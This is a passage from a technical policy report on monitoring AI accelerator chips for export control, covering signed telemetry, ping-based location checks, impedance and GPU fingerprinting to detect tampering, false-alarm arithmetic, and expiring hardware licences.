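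The log is fairly small. An identifier takes 16 bytes and a count takes 12, so a cluster of a million accelerators would need about 28 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this minor next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. The log could still be a burden when messages are small and frequent, but they suggest that intermediate machines could summarise groups of entries.

A developer might also save a half-trained model, reload it as "new" data, and so reset the operation count. The interlock would therefore log a hash of any substantial outside data, and an auditor would have to confirm where the data came from. Alternatively, the system could accept only data whose hash had been on record for some time. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ by chaining runs.

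The scheme does not count work done on another chip if the results never arrive, such as discarded attempts at generating training data. It also needs an accurate operation count from each accelerator. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can get this count from performance counters, the code sent to the accelerator, or an estimate based on power. In practice, building a trustworthy meter on each chip is probably harder than doing the distributed arithmetic.

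### Temperature, voltage, power and memory errors

These readings already exist, but the host relays them unsigned. For example, in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) kept an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, under full load for six hours. Nvidia's host software reported a median temperature of 62°C and a median power draw of 384 watts.

Power is probably the most useful of the four, because it offers a check on the usage meter that does not depend on counting operations. Petrie and Aarne consider it difficult to falsify without physically modifying the hardware, and an existing FlexHEG prototype relies on high-resolution power measurements. That difficulty depends on measuring power somewhere the operator cannot reach. The server's management module can often read power, but it also belongs to the operator.

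Detailed power readings can reveal what kind of job a chip is running, and specialists can sometimes work out secret keys from them. An hourly average would expose much less and still be enough to compare with the usage meter.

A glitching attack lasts only an instant, so an average voltage would not reveal it. Recording the highest and lowest voltage since the chip's last report would be better. Temperature also follows the workload, but it is less sensitive than power.

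Memory errors reveal little about the operator's work and can support an innocent explanation when a chip disappears. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips a year to such failures. A signed history of worsening errors would make it easier to believe that a particular chip had failed.

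### Neighbouring chips

A list of the chips connected to each accelerator would show how large a cluster the operator has built. Nvidia's management programs already give operators this information in detail, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could rely on such software without making tampering easy. The hardware is limited because a server's processor can detect only its own connections, and a network switch can detect only the devices plugged into it. The monitor would therefore have to assemble the full map from many partial lists.

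Petrie and Aarne propose enforcing the list with encryption. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices will exchange data. A small monitoring processor beside each accelerator requests approval from an outside service, along with the public keys of the approved neighbours. It then creates a key for its outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, only to those neighbours. A chip that isn't on the list can't read the data it receives. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3 percent of the chip's computing power, and dedicated circuits could do the work instead.

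A few compromised chips could still defeat this. O'Gara and colleagues describe how an operator might use them to bridge two supposedly separate clusters, passing between them only the averaged updates to a shared model. The list also changes whenever somebody replaces a broken part, so a monitor needs a routine way to approve swaps. The list is also highly sensitive because it shows the scale of a training run and may reveal how the developer divides up the work.

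### Tamper sensors

A chip can report physical intrusion only if a sensor detects it. One common design is a mesh of fine conductors running through the walls of an enclosure. A circuit measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through it. Another design sends radio waves around inside the enclosure and detects changes in how they reflect. Extra sensors can detect laser light, radiation, sudden heating or cooling, and abnormal voltage.

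Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's security standard for cryptographic equipment. An accelerator such as Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and they suggest cooling it in an enclosure by passing air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure.

Most monitors would learn little from the mesh readings, so a signed alarm status is more useful to report. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone should investigate any accelerator that misses a scheduled signal. If each alarm also advanced a monotonic counter, the operator could not hide an intrusion by resetting the sensor. A battery would keep the sensors working while the chip was unpowered in a crate.

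Tamper alarms reveal almost nothing about the operator's computing, but false ones could be a nuisance. If one enclosure in 10,000 gave a false alarm each month, a fleet of 100,000 would produce ten a month.

### Location

GPS cannot reliably show where a chip is. Satellite signals often do not reach the inside of a data center, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that an attacker can fake them with about $200 of equipment. The paper favors *ping-based location verification*, in which a server at a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a random challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes.

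Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so a reply that takes t milliseconds limits the chip's distance d as follows:

d ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100t km

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. Each landmark's round-trip time gives a circle around it, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

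The operator can make the circle larger by delaying the reply or routing it indirectly, but cannot make it too small to contain the chip, because nobody can sign the challenge before it reaches the key. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), co-published by a company that sells location checks, gives the example of a chip in Malaysia and a landmark in Singapore. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so a reply could arrive in as little as 3 milliseconds. If a smuggler moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, a reply through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

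Congestion also adds delay, so the fastest of several replies is the most informative. An implementation plan also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests using the fastest of about 20 pings.

However, 200 km per millisecond is only the limit for ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious monitor would allow 1,500 km for a 10-millisecond reply. Some systems draw smaller circles based on normal internet traffic, which is slower than light in fibre. Suppose that normal traffic can travel only 600 km and back in 10 milliseconds. An operator with a fast private line could then keep the chip 900 km away and still appear to be inside the 600 km circle. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre might make a chip look closer than it is, which is possible with these smaller circles but not with circles based on the physical limit.

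### How accurate the location checks are

Researchers have tried the method on H100 chips, but there is no good figure for its accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype "rudimentary", and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that it used Google Cloud servers as landmarks, but neither gives an error in kilometres. Nvidia's optional fleet software also estimates location from delay, and PC Guide compares its accuracy to that of finding a location from an IP address.

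The best published figures for AI chips come from other chip models. Alpay and Alpay used 168 internet measurement points to place a server with a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center, and 167 points to place one with an older V100 within 270 km. Both tests correctly rejected all 11 false locations. The difference in precision came mostly from how close the nearest measurement point was. In another of their tests, the smallest circle they could draw around the server's possible locations had a radius of 3,168 km, and a server in Sofia could equally have been in Reykjavik.

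The replies in these tests came from the server's network connection, without a signature from the GPU. The tests show that the internet can support this level of accuracy, but not that a particular chip was in the building. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) likewise located internet addresses to within 100 km across much of the area it tested, and was designed to cope with some dishonest landmarks. The accelerator should sign the messages itself, and the server's processor should only relay them. Otherwise the operator could move the accelerator and leave the server behind.

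A stolen key would still defeat the method. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify GPUs by small manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes different parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. The monitor can change the race each time by sending a new *seed*, a number whose expected result it recorded before the chip was sold. In a test of 24 H200s, the program identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time from one run, and every time from the better of two runs.

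But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the journey through the network. An operator who made the program 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Fingerprints may be a useful separate check on identity, but they are not yet fast enough to replace signed pings.

Ping-based checks also work only while a chip is running and connected, so they give a monitor no information during shipping or storage. Avellar and Grunewald estimate the cost at under $1 million for firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for landmarks, which is small for a company like Nvidia.

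A ping reveals nothing about the chip's work. In *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says it would not show exactly where the chip is either. A landmark very close to the data center could locate the chip more precisely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private version in which the chip times the pings itself and reports only that it is in a permitted area. The monitor would then have to trust the chip's clock and calculations as well as its key.

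### The fields compared

The sensitivity ratings below are rough judgments of what a competitor could learn from the data.

| Field | Existing or proposed | Signed or unsigned | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since last restart | Existing | Unsigned | Low |
| Permanent restart count | Proposed | Signed | Low |
| Performance counters | Existing | Unsigned, and the user can reset them | High |
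| Secure usage meter | Proposed | Signed | High for hourly totals, low for "below the limit" |
| Operation log across chips | Proposed | Signed | High for the full log, low for "below the limit" |
| Temperature and voltage | Existing | Unsigned | Low to medium |
| Power | Existing | Unsigned | Medium for hourly averages, high for detailed readings |
| Memory errors | Existing | Unsigned | Low |
| Neighbour list from management software | Existing | Unsigned | High |
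| Neighbour list enforced by encryption | Proposed | Signed | High |
| Enclosure alarm | Proposed for AI accelerators | Signed | Low |
| Location from pings | Prototype | The chip signs the reply and the landmark measures the delay | Low, or medium with a nearby landmark |

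## Recognising a tampered chip from its reports

Tampering with a chip should change some fields in its reports but not others. A monitor can list the ways an operator might tamper with a chip, work out which readings each would have to change, and look for those changes. Researchers have produced some of these changes in experiments. Others are only expected, and a monitor should give them less weight until someone has tampered with a real accelerator and recorded what its reports show.

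### From the tampering to the trace

Altered firmware leaves the most reliable trace. Changing firmware changes its hash, so if the root of trust is sound, the reported measurement will match no reference value. Old firmware can still match a reference value, so a rollback shows up as a drop in the version number. Petrie and Aarne describe a protection in which a chip refuses firmware unless its version number is higher than a value in secure memory. If such a chip reports a lower version number than before, somebody has probably bypassed the protection.

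An attacker can get past secure boot by replacing the firmware and glitching the voltage during the signature check, which Petrie and Aarne call the most common physical attack on secure boot. This attack should leave a wrong firmware measurement and an extreme voltage reading. It may also leave a jump in the restart count, because an attacker usually needs many tries to get the timing right. Some chips repeat the signature check several times to detect inconsistencies, which would be worth reporting too.

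A chip sent to a laboratory stops reporting. When it returns, its time since the last restart is close to zero and its permanent restart count has risen. It may also have new neighbours if technicians have filled its old slot. These are untested expectations, and an ordinary repair would look much the same. At the failure rate given earlier, a fleet of 100,000 would lose more than one chip a day to hardware faults, so these signs are only a reason to look at other evidence.

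Added hardware, such as a probe or an extra chip on the board, may change power draw, signal timing or electrical impedance. Power draw is probably the least useful of these, because a small listening device might use a fraction of a watt, while the accelerator uses up to 1,200 watts. Impedance is more promising, and several experiments have tested it on other kinds of chip.

If an operator corrupts the meter to bypass a usage limit, the meter's count should disagree with the electricity the chip used. A chip that runs at 1,200 watts for 30 days uses 864 kilowatt-hours, which is hard to reconcile with a counter that has barely moved. This mismatch is also only an expectation.

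The table lists the main cases. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure after manufacture.

| Tampering | Trace | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware | Measurement matches no reference value | Follows from the hash, if the root of trust works |
| Rolled-back firmware | Valid measurement with an old version number | Follows from the version check |
| Glitched secure boot | Wrong measurement, extreme voltage, extra restarts | Expected |
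| Removal for laboratory work | Gap, restart, perhaps new neighbours | Expected |
| Removed cooling parts | Changed impedance | Experiment on an FPGA board |
| Added resistor, nearby probe, polished package | Changed impedance | Experiments on FPGA boards |
| Altered wiring between dies | Changed impedance | Experiment on an FPGA, with design changes standing in for tampering |
| Another chip answering in its place | Different timing pattern | Experiments on GPUs, including data center models |
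| Bypassed usage limit | Counter too low for the electricity used | Expected |

### Detecting physical changes through the power supply

Every chip has a *power delivery network*, made up of the regulators, metal layers and capacitors that carry power to its transistors. The network's *impedance* is how much the voltage changes for a given change in current, and it varies with how fast the current changes. Adding, removing or damaging a part of the network changes the impedance, even if the part does nothing else.

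An FPGA can measure this from the inside. Some of its circuits waste power at a chosen frequency, while a *ring oscillator*, a loop of logic gates that runs more slowly when the voltage drops, acts as the voltage sensor. The impedance at that frequency is roughly:

|Z| ≈ V × (f_off − f_on) / (f_off × ΔI)

Here V is the supply voltage, f_off and f_on are the oscillator's speeds with the power-wasting circuits off and on, and ΔI is the extra current. If the supply is 1 volt and the oscillator slows by 2 percent when the circuits draw an extra 0.5 amperes, the impedance is 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 ohms, or 40 milliohms. The chip repeats this measurement at many frequencies to build a profile.

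In *ImpedanceVerif*, Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2023) tested the method on small FPGA boards. They measured each board 105 times at 152 frequencies, altered it, and measured it another 105 times. The table shows the largest difference between the average profiles before and after each change.

| Change to the board | Largest shift (milliohms) | Multiple of normal variation |
|---|---|---|
| None, measured again on another day | 1.67 | 1 |
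| Added a 10-milliohm resistor to the power line | 52.08 | 31 |
| Polished away part of the chip's package | 18.49 | 11 |
| Held an electromagnetic probe close to the chip | 13.65 | 8 |
| Removed eight small capacitors | 5.95 | 3.6 |
| Removed three larger capacitors | 3.83 | 2.3 |

The probe produced that result without touching the chip. The frequency of the largest shift is also a clue to what has changed. Removing the larger capacitors had its greatest effect at about 1.6 kilohertz, removing the smaller ones at about 40 megahertz, and polishing the package at 431 megahertz. One scan takes seconds, while an attacker usually needs minutes or hours to probe a chip.

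These figures are shifts in averages, not error rates. The figure for normal variation comes from repeated measurements at room temperature, so it does not cover years of ageing or the heat of a working data center. Mosavirik and colleagues do not claim the method is complete or free of errors.

In *BackMon*, Mosavirik and Tajik tested whether impedance measurements can reveal preparation for a laser attack. In many modern packages the back of the silicon faces the heat sink, and an attacker who removes the cooling parts can use a laser to read or disturb the transistors from that side. On a board with a 16-nanometre FPGA, they switched off the fan, then removed the fan, the metal heat sink and the heat spreader in turn. They took 110 measurements at each step and repeated the experiment at −5, 5, 25 and 45°C. Every step changed the impedance by clearly more than normal variation at frequencies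 between 100 kilohertz and 10 megahertz.

They again give no error rates. The first step of the attack, switching off the fan, was enough to change the impedance, so a fan that broke on its own could cause a false alarm.

Of these experiments, *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) used the hardware closest in structure to an AI accelerator, a large FPGA. Like many accelerators, it has several pieces of silicon, or *dies*, mounted side by side with high-bandwidth memory on a shared layer of wiring called an *interposer*. Sensors on one die checked the others through their common power supply. They could distinguish a design that used 129 of the connections between two dies from one that used 133. They also detected a small malicious circuit in a neighbouring die and a change in the layout of a circuit two dies away. The experiment simulated all of this tampering by loading different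 designs onto the FPGA, without cutting or probing the interposer.

Monfared and colleagues took 500 or 1,000 readings per set and compared the sets with a standard statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average of a set, s its standard deviation and n the number of readings. They treated any t above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a real difference, and repeated measurements of unaltered designs stayed between those limits. With 500 readings in each set and equal spreads, t reaches 4.5 when the averages differ by only 0.28 standard deviations. The test is so sensitive that small harmless changes, such as a slightly warmer room, could also push t past the threshold.

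An earlier experiment does report error rates, though it used laboratory equipment rather than sensors on the chip. In *PDNPulse*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) touched probes to unpowered circuit boards and compared each board's impedance with that of genuine boards. For one test, they made five normal Arduinos, which are simple hobbyist circuit boards, and five with malicious additions. The method identified all five altered boards with no false alarms.

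Five boards are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A test that wrongly flagged 45 percent of genuine boards would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the five. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a researcher would have to test about 3,000 genuine boards without a false alarm.

None of these impedance experiments used an AI accelerator. Users can't rearrange a GPU's circuits to build a sensor, though they can do this with an FPGA. Mosavirik and colleagues say that other kinds of system would have to be redesigned to include a sensor, so chip makers would probably have to add sensors to future models.

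### Telling one GPU from another

Fingerprints based on small manufacturing differences, like the one tested earlier for checking location, could show that a different chip is responding in place of the expected one, but they do not directly show that someone has altered a chip.

*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) identified individual devices through an ordinary web browser by timing small drawing tasks on different parts of the GPU. The researchers tested 88 consumer devices in nine groups of the same or closely related hardware. Accuracy varied widely. The program identified the right computer among ten with Nvidia GTX 1650 cards 95.8 percent of the time, but the right phone among six Samsung Galaxy S8s only 36.7 percent of the time, where guessing would give 16.7 percent. When the researchers swapped the processors of two computers, the timing fingerprints moved with the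 processors, which is good evidence that the differences come from the silicon. In a 24-day test on 21 computers, accuracy stayed above chance but fell slightly in one of the two browsers.

Data center GPUs have also been tested, in smaller samples. Tee and Happel, whose test of 24 H200s appeared earlier, collected 480 fingerprints. For each GPU and seed, they used eight of the ten runs as the registered record and tried to match the other two. Accuracy was 98.8 percent with a single run (95 percent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5) and 100 percent with two, though the interval for two runs still allows an error rate of up to 1.5 percent. In a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, the single-run error rate of 1.2 percent would mean 1,200 mistakes per round of checks, and a rate of 1.5 percent would mean 1,500.

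Their test was also easier than a monitor's task. The program chose the closest match among 24 registered GPUs, which always included the correct one. A monitor must determine whether a reply came from a particular chip or a different one, possibly one it has never seen. It would have to set a limit on how far a new fingerprint may differ from the registered one. Tee and Happel found that fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied a lot, so a strict limit would flag untampered chips, and loosening it might let substitutes pass. They have not yet tested whether the fingerprints survive transport, power cycling, temperature changes or the passage of time.

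*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) describes a different kind of fingerprint on another data center GPU, based on how long each of the L40's 142 processing blocks takes to fetch data from a shared memory cache. The delay ranges from 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on the block and on which part of the cache holds the data. Two L40s had almost the same average delay, but their patterns across the blocks differed enough for a program to tell them apart every time. The pattern barely changed after an hour at full load. These results are encouraging, but a test on two GPUs is little evidence of how well the method would work on 100,000.

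Timing can also reveal that a chip has been swapped for a different GPU model. Alpay and Alpay found that the H200's processing blocks fall into two groups of 66, with a 31-cycle delay for reaching memory on the other side. The two-die B200 has two groups of 74 and a 30-cycle delay, while the older V100 has no such division. Small differences in how GPUs round numbers provide another check, but according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, they identify only the model, not the individual chip.

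### What to compare a reading with

A monitor has to compare a chip's readings with something, and the most sensitive comparison is usually with the same chip's past readings. Suppose that tampering slows one processing block of an L40 by two cycles. This is at least five times the drift that Alpay and Başaran saw after an hour at full load, so it should stand out against the chip's own record. But the delays of the two L40s they measured typically differed by about 12 cycles from block to block, so the same slowdown would look normal in a comparison with another L40.

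The monitor needs a record of the chip from before the operator received it, since a later record may already reflect tampering. The monitor also has to allow for ageing and repairs. Updating the record automatically would reduce false alarms, but an operator could then tamper with the chip in small steps that each look like normal drift. Keeping the original record as well would make this harder.

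Comparing a chip with its peers (chips of the same model with the same firmware and similar work) requires no early record of that chip. Zhu and colleagues found their altered boards this way. They measured how much genuine boards differ from one another and set the limit at the average difference plus three standard deviations. Peer comparison also filters out changes that affect every chip. If a firmware update raises the power draw of every H100 by 3 percent, none will look unusual.

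Comparing a chip with others in the same building will not reveal tampering if the operator has altered them all, because none will look unusual. Where possible, the monitor should compare each chip with chips run by several operators, using the median rather than the average so that a few altered chips have little effect on the comparison.

The remaining option is to compare the reports with a measurement the operator does not control, such as the reading on a sealed electricity meter or the time a signed reply takes to reach a landmark. This can work even if the operator has altered every chip in the same way.

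The outside power measurement has to be precise enough to detect a few tampered chips. At 1,200 watts each, 100,000 chips use 120 megawatts. A meter for the whole building with an error of 0.5 percent could be wrong by 600 kilowatts, as much as 500 chips use at full power. It could not detect ten chips secretly working at full power, because they would add only 12 kilowatts. A separate meter for each rack would be much more likely to detect them, because a single chip in a rack of 72 accounts for about 1.4 percent of the accelerators' maximum power. Rack meters usually belong to the operator, so the monitor would have to install or seal its own.

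### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose an operator has corrupted the usage meters of 10 chips in a fleet of 100,000 by adding a small circuit to each. The monitor has an impedance test that flags 90 percent of tampered chips and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of untampered ones. These rates are invented, and no published experiment is large enough to show that an impedance test can achieve them.

The test will flag 9 of the 10 tampered chips. It will also flag 0.1 percent of the 99,990 honest chips, or about 100. Only 9 of the 109 flagged chips, roughly 8 percent, are tampered, because honest chips outnumber tampered ones by about 10,000 to 1.

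Suppose the monitor also compares each chip's usage counter with a separate electricity meter. This electricity test also flags 90 percent of tampered chips, but it wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. That is about 1,000 false alarms, too many for the test to be useful alone. But if its errors are independent of the impedance test's errors, it will flag about 8 of the 9 tampered chips and 1 of the 100 honest chips that the impedance test flagged. About 89 percent of the chips that fail both tests are then tampered.

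The same calculation works for any number of independent tests:

odds after a failed test = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

The odds that a chip is tampered start at about 1 to 10,000. Failing the impedance test multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, and failing the electricity test multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. The odds that a chip failing both tests is tampered are therefore about 8 to 1. If a chip fails only the impedance test, the monitor should replace the factor of 90 with the ratio for passing the electricity test, 0.1 / 0.99, which gives about a 1 percent chance that the chip is tampered.

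If the monitor investigates only chips that fail both tests, two of the ten tampered chips go undetected. If it investigated every chip that failed either test, it would expect to find 9.9 of the 10, but it would also have to investigate about 1,100 untampered ones. Requiring both failures makes sense if an investigation means flying an inspector to another country. If it only means asking for another report, the monitor can handle many more false alarms.

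### When the tests are not independent

The impedance and electricity tests could easily make the same mistakes. For example, a broken fan could cause an untampered chip to fail both. In Mosavirik and Tajik's experiment, switching off a fan changed the impedance. It would also make the chip hotter, which would make it use more electricity for the same work.

If the tests are independent, the electricity test flags 1 percent of the honest chips that the impedance test has already flagged, the same share as for honest chips overall. The next table shows what happens if that share is higher, assuming that 8.1 tampered chips still fail both tests.

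| Honest chips with a false impedance alarm that also fail the electricity test | Honest chips that fail both | Share of chips failing both that are tampered |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 | 89% |
| 10% | 10 | 45% |
| 50% | 50 | 14% |
| 100% | 100 | 7% |

In the last row, adding the electricity test is slightly worse than using the impedance test alone, because it removes no false alarms and misses one tampered chip that the impedance test caught.

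Repeating a test reduces false alarms only if its errors vary from day to day. If the impedance test's errors are random and new each day, about 3,000 honest chips will fail at least once in a month, but requiring two failures in a row would leave only one false alarm every ten days or so. If the errors instead come from permanent quirks of particular chips, the same 100 chips will fail every day and repeating the test will not help, though the monitor could inspect those chips once and record that they are normal.

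A monitor can measure this overlap by running both tests on chips known to be untampered. It would need many, because 10,000 of them would yield only about ten false impedance alarms to examine. It can also reduce the overlap by comparing chips at the same temperature and under similar workloads, so that one broken fan does not count as two pieces of evidence.

Detection rates are harder to measure. A monitor can learn how often untampered chips fail a test by watching a fleet of them, but to learn how often tampered chips fail, it has to tamper with some. Even then, the result applies only to the methods it tried. An operator who knows about both tests will look for a method that defeats both, perhaps by attacking something they share, such as the firmware that collects their readings. If one such method works on all ten chips, each test may detect none of them despite a 90 percent detection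 rate in the laboratory. This is another reason to use readings from different parts of the machine, and ideally from at least one instrument outside it.

### Tampering that leaves no trace

Sensors on a chip cannot record what happens while the power is off. Mosavirik and colleagues exclude from their method any attacks on powered-off devices, such as reading a chip's stored memory with an electron microscope. If an operator copies a key this way, the chip's time offline may be the only sign, unless the monitor also checks the chip's fingerprint.

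An operator can also undo a change before the next measurement. Zhu and colleagues exclude attackers who remove their additions before the test. A probe attached for ten minutes and then removed might leave no lasting mark, so a weekly scan would probably miss it.

Attacks that misuse the original firmware, like those described earlier, leave the hash unchanged. If the usage counter and power draw also stay consistent with each other, for example because the operator only wants to copy data, the comparisons above are unlikely to detect the attack.

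The hardest case is tampering that predates the first record. If someone added a backdoor to a whole production run, each chip's reports would match its earlier ones and those of all its peers. An outside meter would also show nothing unusual until someone used the backdoor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the security processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips, which a monitor cannot do remotely.

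## Licences that expire: making a chip ask for permission to keep working

The checks described so far leave a chip running while the monitor looks for signs of tampering. Under *offline licensing*, a chip works only while it holds an unexpired signed licence, so its operator must keep asking the monitor for new ones. The licence is a small file that the chip reads, separate from the legal approval to export the chip, although a regulator could refuse to renew the file if the operator broke the terms of that approval. "Offline" means the chip needs no live connection, because someone can carry the file into the building on a memory stick.

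*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls expiry the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because an operator could block a stop command. The operator gains nothing by blocking a licence renewal, since its chips need the renewal to keep working.

### How a licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal version for chips that already exist. Each licence states which chip it is for, its own serial number and how much work it allows. The monitor signs it with a secret key. The matching public key is part of the chip's firmware, so nobody can replace it without breaking the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. The chip then does the following:

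1. After secure boot, it looks for a licence in its permanent memory.
2. It checks that the signature is valid, that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is a sensible number.
3. If no licence passes, it sends a message asking for one and does no other work.
4. If a licence passes, it permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a usage meter.
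5. The meter counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and returns to step 1.

To make a licence last a week, the monitor multiplies the chip's speed by the number of seconds in a week. For a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second:

10¹⁵ × 604,800 ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ operations

Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. A chip that ticks 1.7 billion times a second would use these up in 6.8 days.

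The serial number prevents an operator from using one licence twice, and the chip's identity prevents the operator from copying one licence to thousands of chips. Both protections depend on memory that the operator cannot rewrite. With ordinary flash memory, an operator could save the contents before using a licence, then restore them and use the licence again. Petrie therefore suggests recording used licences by burning fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. A chip with 100 spare fuses could accept one licence every 18 days on average over a five-year working life.

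Restarts use up licences too, because the chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. If a monitor required weekly restarts to get fresh firmware measurements, 100 fuses would last less than two years.

Petrie describes a variant for chips without suitable memory. The chip generates a random number every time it starts and accepts only a licence issued in response to that number. It then needs no record of old licences, but it can't resume work after a restart until the monitor has replied.

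### What the firmware design needs, and where it is weak

Petrie lists secure boot, rollback protection and secure permanent memory as the essential security features for expiring licences. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three, though it doesn't show how much of the memory is free. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, and that chips could have the licensing feature within a year. A firmware update could also add it to chips already sold.

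But the operator would have to install that update and then permanently raise the lowest firmware version that the chip accepts. Otherwise, the operator could go back to an older signed version with no licence check. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. This might persuade an ordinary company, but a smuggler who already has the chips could ignore it. If a later release has a flaw that lets users skip the licence check, an operator can also stay on that version indefinitely.

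Petrie acknowledges that physical attacks on the meter or throttle remain possible unless the hardware changes too. Comparing several meters helps only if a mismatch has a consequence, such as cancelling the rest of the allowance. Petrie's main defence is that physical attacks may be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. This is a reasonable defence against a smuggling company but a weaker one against a state. It gives no protection if someone steals the monitor's signing key, because the thief could then make valid licences for every chip.

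Companies have already sold similar products. Nvidia licenses some of its software through a server in the customer's building that has no connection to Nvidia, so the customer's staff download licences and load them by hand. Intel On Demand used licences to unlock extra features in server processors. *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Intel has since wound down the programme and archived its public code in November 2025. Both products show that a company can deliver licences to machines it doesn't control, but few customers would have opened up a processor in a laboratory to avoid paying for a feature.

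### Thousands of locks on one chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie proposes replacing the single firmware check with *security blocks*. Each block would control a simple but essential part of the chip, such as an adder or a switch that routes data.

Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random nonce, the operator forwards it to the monitor, and the monitor returns a licence that is valid only for that nonce. If the allowance runs out, the block stops its part of the chip, and the chip's calculations go wrong. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the adjacent circuits.

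A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. The blocks store only a public key, so an attacker has no secret to extract. Petrie also suggests mixing several types of block, including some that use no cryptography, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not unlock them all.

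The main aim is to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Petrie treats open attacks on the chips by a state as a more ambitious case. Ansari notes a drawback, which is that the blocks are exposed across the chip with no single protective boundary around them.

The chip also has to send out all those nonces. Petrie estimates that they total about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each would come to 160 kilobytes. The operator of an isolated data center might object to sending them, because random numbers look like encrypted data and could be used to smuggle out secrets. Each restart requires new licences, so a site that receives them by courier would have to wait for a delivery after every power cut.

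No one has built this design yet. Chip makers would need years to build the blocks into a new generation of accelerators, and older chips would remain in use for years after that. In April 2026, Ansari still classed both hardware off-switches and remote disablement as needing research and development, the category for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

### Choosing the terms of a licence

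Operations are the closest measure to what rules on AI training usually limit, but a budget of operations doesn't run out at a predictable time. A budget of 6 × 10²⁰ operations that would last a week at full speed lasts two and a half weeks at 40 percent, so a late request may only mean that the chip had less work to do. A budget of clock cycles runs down more steadily while the chip is on, but neither budget shrinks while the chip is in storage.

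Having a licence expire on a calendar date gives the monitor a definite deadline and makes hoarded licences useless after that date. The chip then needs a clock that keeps running without outside power. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might slow such a clock by changing its surroundings or interfering with its power supply. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, combines a budget with a time window, and the chip halts when either runs out. This combination seems best for remote monitoring if the clock is trustworthy.

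A short licence limits how long a diverted chip can keep working, but gives an honest operator less time to recover from an outage. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that an operator who loses its connection can send requests by satellite or courier. With weekly licences, a monitor overseeing 100,000 chips would issue a licence every six seconds on average. A server could do this easily, but people could not review each request.

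How long a chip can run after the monitor stops issuing licences depends on both the number of unused licences and the length of each one. Petrie recommends letting a chip store several so that its work is not interrupted. If an operator holds three unused weekly licences for a chip as well as the one in use, the chip can run for up to four more weeks. The monitor can limit the stockpile by issuing more licences only after it receives signed proof that the chip has used its earlier ones.

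An expired chip could stop completely or slow down. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which the chip falls to 1 percent of normal performance, which would leave a smuggler's 2,400 chips with the computing power of 24. Some of Nvidia's software already works this way, running at full speed for 20 minutes and then slowing down if it has not obtained a licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests a permanent set of allowed uses instead, such as work on small clusters, which would limit the issuer's power over the operator. Any loophole in those rules would be hard to close later. Even if it stops all other work, an expired chip should still be able to sign reports, because otherwise the monitor can't distinguish it from a broken one.

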